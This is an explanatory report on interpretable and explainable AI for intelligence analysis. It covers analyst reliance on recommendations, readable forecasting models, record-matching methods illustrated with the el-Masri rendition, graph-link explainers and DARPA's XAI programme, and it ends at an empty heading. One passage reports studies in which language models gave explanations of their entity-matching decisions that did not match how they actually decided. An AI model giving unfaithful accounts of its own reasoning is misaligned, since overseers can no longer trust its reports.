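A lower threshold, c, means that a person needs less evidence to accept a theme. Compared with no AI, recommendations lowered c by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. With a fall of 0.34, someone who accepts 69 percent of real themes and 31 percent of false ones would instead accept 80 percent and 44 percent. Average accuracy would barely change if real and false themes were equally common, but for a rare event such as a mobilisation, the same shift would mean many more false warnings. People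 who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

The one experiment with professionals gives less support for withholding recommendations. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 trauma clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display summarising the patient's information did not significantly improve decisions compared with no AI. Adding a recommendation to the display did produce a significant improvement over no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. However, the difference between the two displays was not significant. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many clinicians had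 already made an initial decision, so it often served as a check on their own view.

An agency could copy that order for the mobilisation warning by having the analyst fill in her own table of hypotheses before she sees the figure of 0.79. It is uncertain whether this would help her, because none of these four experiments included intelligence analysts. She would probably have time if the warning was due in a week, but with an hour to decide she would be closer to the position of the trauma clinicians.

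## Models that can be read directly

The model behind the mobilisation warning is a formula with four numbers, so an analyst can work out by hand what the warning would have been without the field hospital. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Readable models can compete with opaque ones at forecasting unrest from a table of country statistics. Finding a launcher in a photograph is much harder for them, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

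### Why an explanation cannot match its model

Many post-hoc methods explain a black box by fitting a simple second model to it, as LIME does around a single message. Rudin concludes that these explanations must be wrong for some inputs, because a second model that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary. If the two models agree on 90 percent of inputs, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which.

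A second model built to explain the first can predict its outputs well and still rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data, without using race itself.

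This argument works best against second models that stand in for the original. Some explanations make smaller claims that can be exactly true. For example, the developers learned a fact about the network by painting the vehicle out of the quarry image, although most of the network's workings remained unexplained. Rudin objects that such explanations leave out too much. She shows an image whose heat map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heat map for "transverse flute". Whether a true but partial explanation is enough depends on the decision.

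Two of her other reasons apply directly to analysts. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot tell whether to allow for it separately. An analyst can see that the mobilisation formula has no input for a ceasefire, and can therefore account for one without counting it twice. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms will contain an error, compared with 3 percent for a model with three inputs.

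*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further and doubts that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box.

### Four families and how to read them

The simplest readable models add up weights. The mobilisation model is a logistic regression, in which each weight is the amount a sign adds to the logarithm of the odds of mobilisation. With a weight of 2.0, the hospital therefore multiplies the odds by about 7.4, whatever the other signs are. A developer could turn the formula into a point score by giving 3 points for bridging trucks, 4 for the hospital and 2 for cancelled leave, with a warning at 7 or more. The score gives the same warnings as the formula for all eight combinations of signs, and an analyst could memorise it.

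Weights are easy to misread when inputs rise and fall together. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of New York apartment prices that gives the total number of rooms a negative weight. The weight only compensates for the overlap between rooms and bedrooms, but a reader might conclude that an extra room lowers the price.

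An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

If the agency counted bridging trucks instead of recording only whether any were present, the truck curve might rise until the count reached 60 and then fall, because the largest gatherings in the training data were for annual parades. Anyone who looked at the plot would notice the dip, and the developers could correct it. To explain one warning, the analyst reads each curve at its input's current value and adds up the results. But a purely additive model cannot represent a combination, such as trucks that matter only when pontoons are nearby. Developers can add a term for that pair and plot it as a small grid, although few people would read dozens of grids.

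Prototype networks, which are designed for images, store patches from training pictures, such as a launch tube or a row of wheels, and measure how closely parts of a new image resemble each one. The score is a weighted sum of these resemblances, so the software can show part of the quarry image beside the training patch it matched. An analyst can follow the sum, but not how the network calculates each resemblance from its internal numbers. Two patches may match because of their gravel while the analyst assumes they match because of their shape.

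A concept bottleneck works in two stages. A network first estimates named features, called concepts, and a simple formula then makes the decision from those estimates alone. An invented formula for launchers could be

z = −3 + 2.5 × (eight wheels) + 3 × (launch tube) − 4 × (crane hook)

with z converted to a probability as in the mobilisation model. Suppose the network gives the quarry vehicle 0.95 for eight wheels, 0.80 for a launch tube and 0.10 for a crane hook. The probability of a launcher is then 0.80. If the analyst finds an earlier picture that shows the hook, she can set that concept to 1, and the probability drops to 0.10. A heat map gives her no way to correct the model like this. In return, people have to label the concepts in the training pictures, and the formula cannot use a sign that nobody thought to name.

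### What a concept label can hide

The formula receives numbers such as 0.80 instead of a yes or no, and those numbers can carry information unrelated to the label. If developers train both stages together, the network might learn to give 0.80 to launch tubes on gravel pads and 0.60 to equally visible tubes elsewhere, because that improves the final score. The formula would show "launch tube" as the main reason even though part of the value came from the pad. Researchers call this leakage. The selector that encoded its answer in a full stop or a comma had a similar fault.

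Training the two stages separately reduces leakage. Developers can also paint out the pad and check whether the value for the tube changes, or round every concept's value to 0 or 1. Rounding also discards legitimate information, since 0.55 and 0.95 both become 1, so a drop in accuracy afterward does not prove leakage.

### When readability costs accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule, although DARPA assumed it when it launched its explainable AI programme. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of past arrests. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing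 it. She also reports that three if-then rules using only age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

The gap is often small on such tables because the people who chose the columns have already found many of the useful features. Much of what remains is noise, which a more flexible model can easily memorise, especially if it has only a hundred or so examples of the event.

Models that can be read directly are poorly suited to images and speech. If a launcher moves ten metres to the left, the pixels at both places change, so a model that gives each pixel a fixed weight cannot detect it. Two people saying the same word produce quite different sound waves. A network has to build its own features from such data, and people can't read those features. Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks make only the last step readable and leave an opaque network underneath.

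Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, but argues that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. In the ERASER tests on text, restricting a model to a selected passage reduced its accuracy on film reviews but not on claim checking.

Rudin writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her experience covers health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data are mostly tables, so it is weak evidence about satellite imagery. She also writes that interpretable models face a commercial obstacle, because a company cannot easily charge for each prediction if its customers can compute the result themselves.

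### Forecasting political instability

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA, tested a readable model on a problem that intelligence agencies care about, forecasting civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses of democracy or state authority two years ahead. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the work. The group used a form of logistic regression to compare 117 onsets between 1955 and 2003 with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years. The final model has four variables.

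| Variable | Comparison | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Regime type, in five categories | Partial democracy with factionalism against full autocracy | 37 times higher |
| Infant mortality, relative to the world average | 75th percentile against 25th | 6.6 times higher |
| Conflict in neighbouring states | Four or more neighbours with major civil or ethnic conflict against fewer | 22 times higher |
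| State-led discrimination | High level against at least one minority, compared with none at that level | 1.9 times higher |

The four-variable model classified just over 80 percent of both the onsets and the stable cases correctly. Neural networks did not do substantially better, although the researchers had expected to need many variables and complicated interactions. James Fearon and David Laitin's ten-variable model, which was designed for civil wars, identified 71 percent of the onsets in the same data, compared with 82 percent for the four-variable model.

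For a harder test, the team forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data. Of the 21 onsets, 18 occurred in countries that the model had ranked in the top fifth for risk. The top fifth also included 233 cases in which the country stayed stable, so only about 7 percent of the warnings were right. That accuracy is good enough for choosing which countries to study more closely, but far too low to support a key judgment. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), analysts were offered the model as a supplement to traditional analysis.

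The political scientist James Vreeland criticized the "factionalism" variable because its coders had counted low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, as part of it. The model might therefore have been using violence to predict violence, a problem similar to leakage. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest to the model, and the effect of regime type did not change significantly. They could run this check because factionalism was a named variable in the model.

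The model went out of date even though it could be read directly. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's predictive power had peaked in 1995–2004, the decade the original team had used to test it, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

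In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) set out to follow Rudin's advice. They could not reuse the four variables because one of them, discrimination, relied on data that nobody had updated since 2009. Their software started with no variables and kept adding whichever one improved the forecasts most, until adding another brought no significant gain. It stopped at three: type of government, infant mortality and years since the last instability.

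The one-year-ahead model scored 0.108 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of correct warnings as one moves down the ranking. Random ranking would score about 0.02, the base rate. The model therefore ranks countries far better than chance, but most of its warnings are wrong. Baillie and colleagues also provide a counterfactual for each forecast. They justify their design by saying that policymakers are more likely to act on forecasts they can understand, but they did not test this claim.

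### Newer conflict forecasts

More complex models do better on some forecasting tasks. The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), a research project based in Uppsala and Oslo, held a competition to predict changes in the number of conflict deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that complex models using large datasets were the best individual tools but were hard to interpret. On common measures, most entries still did worse than a forecast of no change.

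The no-change forecast does well because 87 percent of monthly country records contain no deaths. It is fully readable but useless for warning, because it can never predict an outbreak. Two entries in the next competition have a milder version of this limitation. One forecasts directly from each country's recent death counts, and the other fits a simple statistical distribution to past counts. Their developers call both transparent but acknowledge that the first cannot predict a change in trend and the second cannot predict an outbreak.

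*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) also uses only past conflict and reports an average precision of 0.27, a measure similar to Baillie's. The two figures are not comparable because the 2025 model forecasts fighting month by month in small grid cells in Africa, where fighting tends to continue, while Baillie and colleagues forecast new instability in countries that were stable. The 2025 model's final step is a machine-learning ensemble, which is harder to read than the conflict patterns that go into it.

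Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, traces each forecast to similar past patterns, so an analyst can look up what happened in those cases and judge whether the comparison is fair. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) combines machine learning with generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. Both works present their models as interpretable, but neither description shows that analysts forecast better with them.

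### Equally good models, different reasons

Baillie and colleagues found that earlier models of instability used anywhere from three to ten variables, with little agreement on which ones. Models often differ in this way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built one model of apartment prices with two features and another with eight. Each explained 82 percent of the variation in prices, and they gave the same rounded price for all the ordinary apartments in the experiment. A buyer who asked why an apartment cost $800,000 could get an answer based on two features or on eight, and each answer would be faithful to its model.

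Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. This supports Rudin's position, because there is then a fair chance that one of those models is simple. But it also limits what an analyst can conclude from a readable model's reasons. Suppose one mobilisation model relies on trucks and another on fuel deliveries, and the two appeared together in every past case. The models would have identical records until an army received its fuel by pipeline, without the trucks.

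Goldstone and colleagues concluded that political institutions matter more than economic conditions for predicting instability, and suggested that institutions may be easier to reform than income or terrain. Bowlsby and colleagues warn against treating successful predictions as evidence for a particular cause. An analyst can therefore use the model to tell a customer that a country resembles others that became unstable, but needs separate evidence to say that factionalism will bring down its government.

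An agency can reduce the problem by fitting several equally good models. If they all rank a country as high risk, the forecast does not depend on which one the agency uses, even if the reasons for it do. If the rankings differ, the agency should tell the customer.

### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and eight facts about each. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or all eight of those facts, and participants either saw its weights or did not. The fourth experiment used only the two-fact model.

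One test apartment had an unusual layout, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price for this apartment was far too high. The table shows whether people who saw the model's weights were better or worse at correcting that price.

| Participants | What was different about the experiment | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected the price less |
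| 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Corrected the price less |
| 1,000 | Participants made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 800 | Half were warned that the apartment was unusual | Corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors on apartments with an odd combination of rooms. The researchers suggest that the weights distracted participants from the odd combination, which is consistent with the warning's effect.

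The participants were members of the public doing one task with one kind of model. An analyst who has covered a country for ten years may be quicker to notice something unusual about it. But the remedies are easy enough to try with analysts. Software could flag a case that is unlike the training data, and could prompt analysts to enter their own estimate before showing the model's.

Readable weights did help the researchers themselves, who chose the three-bathroom apartment because the weights showed that the model would overprice it. Agency testers could do the same with the Task Force's model. Its weights put full autocracies at the lowest risk of any regime type, so testers could attach a warning to the forecast for any autocracy where crowds were already in the streets.

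## Explaining identity matches and inferred links between people

Agencies also use models to decide whether two records describe the same person and whether two people have an unrecorded connection. Unlike a forecast of unrest, which concerns a whole country, a mistake in either of these judgments can affect one individual. An interpretable method for matching records has existed since 1969, but many newer matching models are as opaque as the launcher detector.

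### How one wrong merge spreads

Suppose the agency wants to know who sent the message about the tubes. It holds airline passenger lists, phone subscriber records and a watch list of suspected arms dealers, and no single identifier appears in all three. Deciding which records refer to the same person is called entity resolution. The software first puts names and dates into a common format. Comparing a million passengers with a million subscribers would mean a trillion pairs, so the software compares only pairs that share something, such as a birth year. If it selects pairs by birth year and a clerk mistyped one, it never scores the true pair, so there is no score to explain. The software scores the remaining pairs and merges those above a threshold. A careful agency has a person review borderline pairs.

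The merged records go into a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and events joined by connections such as "phoned" or "travelled with". Suppose the software merges the quarry owner with an arms broker on the watch list who has the same surname and birth year. The owner has 60 contacts and the broker has 40, and the two groups were unconnected before the merge. Afterwards, each of the owner's contacts is two steps from each of the broker's, which makes 2,400 newly linked pairs. The graph also places an arms broker at the quarry, and an analyst could take that as independent support for the launcher.

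A false match also makes further false matches more likely. The merged record has two phone numbers and two addresses, and a new record may need to match only one of these details to be added. Some systems also chain matches, so if record A matches B and B matches C, the system treats all three as one person, even if A and C have different birth years.

### Adding up the evidence field by field

When records share no unique identifier, the classical approach is a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, as Smith and Elliot note in *Improving record linkage via Occam's razor*. It gives each field two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. A field then adds one of two weights to the score:

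if the field agrees: log₂(m / u)

if the field disagrees: log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

The weights are in bits, so one bit doubles the odds of a match and minus one bit halves them. They are the same weights of evidence as in the mobilisation example, with logarithms to base 2.

The passenger database covers a million people, including the broker on the watch list, so the chance that any given record, such as the quarry owner's, belongs to the broker starts at one in a million.

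| Evidence | m | u | Weight in bits | Odds of a match so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | −19.9 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | 1 to 10,500 |
| Birth year agrees | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.6 | 1 to 220 |
| Passport number disagrees | 0.95 | 0.00001 | −4.3 | 1 to 4,400 |

Before rounding, the three fields add up to 7.8 bits, which multiplies the odds of a match by about 226 but still leaves them at about 4,400 to 1 against. The odds are still long because, among a million people, about 200 would share the broker's surname and birth year by chance. Nearly all of them would have a different passport number and so would score 7.8 bits, the same as the quarry owner.

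The starting odds matter as much as the fields. If a reliable source had reported that the broker was one of 200 passengers on a flight, and the quarry owner had been on it, the same 7.8 bits would give a probability of about 53 percent. If the passport numbers had agreed, that field would have added 16.5 bits and made the match almost certain, even if the broker could have been any of a million people.

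Splink, free software from the UK Ministry of Justice, uses this method and draws the breakdown as a waterfall chart, with one bar for the starting odds and one for each field. According to Real World Data Science (2023), it can draw the chart for any pair of records and has processed more than 100 million records. The chart shows the exact calculation behind the score, whereas a heat map or a set of LIME weights is an approximation. The bars are the only terms in the sum that produced the score, so removing a field changes the total by exactly the height of its bar, and an analyst can check the sum with a calculator.

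The chart accurately shows how the score was calculated, but it can't show whether 0.95 and 0.01 are the right values for the people in question. Splink's developers advise users to check whether each m and u value makes sense (*m u parameters chart*). The m value for passports is a good one to check first, because people renew their passports and two genuine records of the same person from different decades will often disagree. With m at 0.5 instead of 0.95, the disagreement lowers the score by only one bit, and the odds against the match fall from 4,400 to 1 to about 440 to 1.

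### Common names and changing spellings

The u of 0.01 for surnames is an average over all surnames. If one person in ten in the border region has the broker's surname, agreement on it is worth 3.2 bits instead of 6.6. Agreement on a surname that one person in 100,000 has is worth 16.5 bits. A matcher that uses the average therefore overstates the evidence against people with common surnames. The standard remedy is to set u for each surname by how often it occurs, and the Splink paper, *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*, lists this among the software's features. The frequencies have to come from the right population, because a surname that is rare in London may be common in the border region.

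Transliteration causes the opposite mistake. An Arabic surname can reach a database as al-Masri, El-Masri or Elmasry, depending on who wrote it down. If the software compares the letters exactly, two spellings of one name count as a disagreement, and the surname contributes −4.3 bits instead of +6.6. This difference of almost 11 bits multiplies the odds against a true match by about 1,900. Developers can add a middle category, with its own m and u, for names that are similar but not identical, as the tutorial *partial match weights* (2023) describes. Different people are more likely to have similar names by chance than identical ones, so this category needs a lower weight than an exact match.

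A mismatch on name may be weak evidence against a match because spellings vary. Splink's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* notes that a mismatch on gender may count more heavily, because clerks are more likely to enter names differently.

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent once we know whether the records match, and names and birthplaces are not. Suppose two random people have a 1 percent chance of sharing a birthplace, but two people with the same regional surname have a 30 percent chance. Once the surnames match, agreement on birthplace should add 1.7 bits, but a matcher that assumes independence adds 6.6. Birth dates can cause a similar error, because officials often write January 1 for people who don't know theirs. A waterfall chart doesn't show whether two bars count the same fact twice, so the analyst can spot such problems only if she knows the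 region.

### Khaled el-Masri

Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen of Lebanese descent, took a bus to Macedonia on December 31, 2003. By his account, Macedonian officers held him in a hotel for 23 days and then handed him to the CIA, which flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan. The CIA released him in Albania in late May 2004. No public document suggests that software made the identity match, but a matching program could make most of the same mistakes.

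Accounts of El-Masri's arrest differ. *CIA documents reveal details about renditioned German* (Knight, 2016) attributes it solely to a name he shared with an al-Qaeda suspect. *Secrets and lies* (Grieve, 2005) describes the names as similar and the suspect as an associate of a 9/11 hijacker. Macedonian officials told investigators that border police had suspected a forged passport, partly because he was born in Kuwait but claimed German citizenship, and that Interpol had no warrant for him. The European Court of Human Rights' *El-Masri v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012) also quotes Dick Marty, a Swiss senator who investigated for the Council of Europe. Citing a confidential source, Marty reported that Macedonian intelligence sent the CIA a full description of El-Masri and asked whether he had contact with terrorists, and that the CIA said he did. If so, Macedonia detained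 him because of a match without seeing any of the evidence behind it.

The CIA Inspector General's *The Rendition and Detention of German Citizen Khalid al-Masri* (2007) reports that officers in the agency's bin Laden unit believed he was a terrorist using that name as an alias and that his passport was false. Their belief about the passport removed most of the evidence that could have cleared him, because a forged passport's name, birth date and number don't count for or against a match. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, m for those fields falls to about the same value as u, so their weights fall to about zero. Only the name was left as evidence. If one man in 2,000 had that name in some spelling, 500 men in a million would have it.

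The CIA could have restored the other fields by examining the passport. Its experts examined it only in early March 2004, after an officer found it in an unopened box on a colleague's desk, and they judged it genuine. The Inspector General concluded that officers had not taken responsible steps to verify the passport holder's identity.

The supposed identity match came with a supposed link to an al-Qaeda operative in Sudan. That link was the basis for the transfer, and the CIA Inspector General called it tenuous and circumstantial. When officers who had questioned him wrote in February that nothing justified holding him, headquarters replied that he was in detention because they could not resolve whether he had terrorist ties. The match was therefore treated as valid until someone disproved it. Two officers continued to insist that they knew he was "bad".

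### Matchers that learn

A neural matcher takes two whole records and returns a score. It can learn from examples that two spellings belong to one name, or that a free-text note about a "brother in Hamburg" is relevant to a match, without anyone defining a field for it. However, the score is not a sum of weights, so explaining it requires a separate method.

*LEMON* (2021) adapts LIME to pairs of records by altering one record at a time. It also estimates how much the match score would rise if a value from one record appeared in the other. When the model has rejected a pair, an analyst can use that estimate to decide what to look for. For example, if a matching phone number would turn the rejection into a match, she might check the phone records.

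CERTA, another method for record matching, replaces fields instead of blanking or deleting them. Suppose a model matches the quarry owner to the broker. CERTA finds another passenger whom the model does not match to the broker and copies that passenger's details into the owner's record, in different combinations, until the model no longer matches the two records. It repeats this with many passengers. If the decision changed 80 times and the birth year was among the replaced fields in 60 of those cases, the birth year gets a score of 0.75. Because the replacements are real values, the altered records look more like the model's training data than records with missing fields do.

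Language models can also match records, and will give reasons if asked. *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023) has GPT-4 explain its decisions in a fixed structure, so that developers can combine the explanations from many pairs and look for patterns. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decisions. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested three language models on ten datasets, mostly lists of products. Each model had to say whether two records matched, score the importance of each field and propose a change that would flip its answer.

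The researchers asked for the same explanation with three differently worded prompts and compared the rankings of fields. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 often scored between 0 and 0.5, and ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6. The fields a model ranked as most important also often differed from those it changed to flip the answer. For ChatGPT-5, only about a third of the changed fields were among those it had ranked as most important. When the explanations covered individual words instead of fields, the overlap was 5 percent or less for all three models.

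Teofili and colleagues generated the dataset that most resembles an identity file. Its records have 105 text fields, including people's names, postal addresses and company names, with typing errors and abbreviations added. ChatGPT-5 matched these records almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99, but the models' explanations became much less faithful. An agency that saw only the F1 score would miss this drop in faithfulness.

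Methods such as LEMON and CERTA gave significantly more trustworthy explanations, but they query the model many times for each pair, which is very expensive with a large language model. The researchers' compromise uses the model's own reasons to choose a few fields and tests only those, which cuts the cost to as little as a tenth. None of this work used travel or watch-list data, so the figures are a reason to test a matcher's explanations, but they don't estimate how well an agency's matcher would do.

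A simpler test, which needs no explanation method, is to change one detail in a matching pair and see whether the model's output changes. *Learning from Natural Language Explanations for Generalizable Entity Matching* (2024) does this with product descriptions, for example by changing a 128-gigabyte memory drive to a 32-gigabyte one, because a model may simply count shared words. An agency could change one passport number in a pair of records that agree on everything else and see whether the score moves.

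### Links that a model predicts

Once the graph exists, software can also propose connections that nobody has observed. It might report a probable business relationship between the quarry owner and a smuggler in the next province, with a score of 0.87.

The easiest explanation to read is a path between two people, for instance that the quarry owner phoned a garage that the smuggler pays. The path is informative if the garage has twelve customers. If the shared contact is instead a phone company's helpline, half the province has the same path. Some models compute their scores by counting such paths, so for them the path is a faithful explanation. Others convert each person into a list of numbers and compute the score from the two lists. Software can still find an equally convincing path between the two people afterwards, but it may have nothing to do with the score.

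Graph neural networks sit between the two. They update each person's list of numbers from the lists of that person's neighbours, so connections do affect the score, but in ways nobody can trace by hand. GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for the few connections that matter. It gives every nearby connection a number between 0 and 1, scales the connection's influence by that number, and adjusts all the numbers to minimise

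−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M)) + λ Σ σ(M)

A is the set of connections, σ(M) holds the numbers between 0 and 1, and P is the network's probability for its original prediction y. The first term grows if the prediction weakens, and the second grows if too many connections remain. The network does not change. The remaining connections form a small piece of the graph that is nearly enough to produce the prediction.

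Researchers first tested such methods on artificial graphs in which they had planted a shape, such as five points arranged like a house, and checked whether the explanation recovered it. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) showed that a faithful explanation can fail this test, because a trained network may recognise the house from two of its walls or from something else entirely. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a broader comparison by Amara, Ying and colleagues, measured how the prediction changed when the highlighted connections were removed, or when only those were kept. On the artificial graphs, the best performer was a version of PageRank, which ranks connections by the shape of the graph without using the model. Gradient methods did better on more complicated graphs, and no method won on every measure.

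PaGE-Link (2023), one of the successors built for predicted links, confines the explanation to short paths between the two people and avoids points with very many connections, such as the helpline. In the paper's own survey, its explanations were preferred to those of other methods in about 79 percent of responses, which is evidence of plausibility. Most tests of faithfulness have dealt with classifying single points in a graph, so there is less evidence of faithfulness for links between people, where an agency would need it.

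### What an analyst should see

An analyst who has to approve a merge or use a link needs more than a score and a list of supporting reasons.

| What to show | For a merge | For a predicted link |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Fields that agree, and how common each shared value is | Paths between the two people, and how many others have the same path |
| Evidence against | Fields that disagree, and fields that are blank | Contact or travel that the relationship would normally leave behind, and that is absent |
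| Source records | Each field as originally written, with its date and supplier | The record behind each step of the path |
| Next-best candidate | The runner-up and its score, and the number of ties | Others whom the model scores about as highly |
| Undo | The separate records, and every product that used the merge | The same, for the link |

Showing the next-best candidate would have immediately revealed the problem with the quarry owner's match. His score of 7.8 bits looks impressive alone, but 200 other records have the same score. For links, the most important entry is the source record, because a path may include a connection that the model only predicted. If the software draws predicted and observed connections the same way, one prediction can be used as evidence for another.

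Undoing a merge is easy only if the agency planned for it. If the software overwrites two records with a combined one, nobody can later tell which phone number came from which person. An agency can withdraw a merge if its system keeps the original records and stores the merge as a separate decision, with a date and a name attached. The harder part is finding and correcting the links, scores and reports that relied on the merge. Anyone placed on a watch list because of it will also need a way to get off.

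The CIA concluded in mid-March 2004 that it had no grounds to hold el-Masri. It released him more than two months later, after officials had argued over how to return him. Some senior managers had hoped to do so without telling the German government.

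## The DARPA explainable AI programme

An analyst who receives an identity match, a launcher detection or a flagged message has to decide whether to pursue it, report it or drop it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built its explainable AI programme partly around that decision. It conceived the programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and funded the work from May 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems that remained highly accurate.

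### Why DARPA chose intelligence analysis

The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributes the problem of explainability partly to AI's success. Early systems reasoned with explicit rules and could print their steps, but they were expensive and worked poorly in the real world. Machine-learning models worked much better but left no readable record of their reasoning.

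DARPA picked two areas for test problems, autonomy and data analytics. In the autonomy area, an operator decides which missions to give a drone or another self-directed system. The data analytics example comes from intelligence analysis. An algorithm searches a huge collection of images, video and text and recommends items to an analyst, who chooses which ones deserve more resources and which to cite as evidence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) illustrates this with software that reports two trucks being loaded and explains that conclusion to the analyst.

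DARPA listed three difficulties for this analyst. She has to weed out the algorithms' many false alarms, notice when their models drift, and spend time working out whether each item supports or contradicts the hypotheses she is considering.

Explanations suit some of the analyst's tasks better than others. A heat map centred on a gravel pad can help her dismiss a false alarm. Drift shows up in error rates over many images, so an explanation of one detection reveals little about it. Whether a launcher at a quarry points to an attack depends on the army and the region, which an explanation of the detector doesn't cover. DARPA's description also starts when the analyst receives a recommendation, so it leaves out launchers that the algorithm never flags.

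### Eleven development teams and a team of psychologists

David Gunning managed the programme until 2019, and David Aha led its evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory, the government's evaluator. Their paper, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describes eleven teams from universities and companies that each built a model and an interface that explained it to users. Eight worked on data analytics. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation.

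DARPA suggested three strategies to the developers. They could change a neural network so that it learned features people recognise, train a model that people can read directly, or experiment on a finished black box and fit a simpler model to it, as LIME does. Raytheon BBN, one of the contractors, built a system that answered questions about pictures and explained its answers in a sentence, for instance that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. The system also highlighted parts of the picture, retrieved similar cases and gave evidence against the other possible answers. Rutgers University's software chose the few training examples that would best teach a person how the model decides. Charles River Analytics added concepts to a model's internal representation, or removed them, and turned the effects into a narrative about what had caused an output.

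These teams' test material included film clips, news sites, street scenes with pedestrians and cooking videos, but no real intelligence. The closest match to an imagery analyst's work was probably xView, a public collection of overhead images that the University of California, Berkeley, team planned to use.

### The model behind the tests

The psychologists proposed that an explanation changes the user's mental model, which is her understanding of how the system works and when it fails. In their account, a better mental model improves her performance with the system and replaces her initial trust or mistrust with appropriate trust, so that she uses the system where it is reliable and not elsewhere.

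*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed ways to measure the steps in this chain. It also proposed measuring curiosity, because curiosity motivates people to look for explanations. The table applies the programme's main measures to the quarry detector.

| Measure | How researchers assess it | Example for the quarry detector |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness of the explanation | Compare its features with criteria set in advance | Check whether the caption is clear and complete |
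| Satisfaction | Ask users to rate its completeness, usefulness and accuracy | Ask the analyst to rate the caption "eight-wheeled chassis, raised launch tube" |
| Understanding | Ask users to predict what the system will do in new cases | Ask her whether the detector would box an empty pad |
| Task performance | Have users do the job that the system supports | Have her separate launchers from cranes |
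| Appropriate trust and reliance | See whether users know when to trust the system | Count the correct boxes she accepts and the wrong ones she rejects |

An analyst could rate the caption highly for satisfaction and then fail the test of understanding, because the caption would lead her to expect no box around an empty pad, but the detector responds mainly to the pad. Asking users for predictions therefore indirectly tests whether an explanation is faithful, provided the researchers include a case where an unfaithful explanation would lead users to the wrong prediction.

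Understanding a model does not guarantee better performance either. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a simple model's weights helped people predict its outputs but did not help them use it better. Researchers therefore have to measure decisions directly to find out whether an explanation improves them.

The evaluators planned to compare four conditions: an explainable system with its explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. The comparison with the standard system matters because an explainable model may be less accurate. For example, analysts might judge 80 percent of detections correctly with the standard system, 74 percent with the explainable system without explanations, and 79 percent with them. The explanations would add five points, but the agency would still do slightly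 better with the standard system.

### How independent the evaluation was

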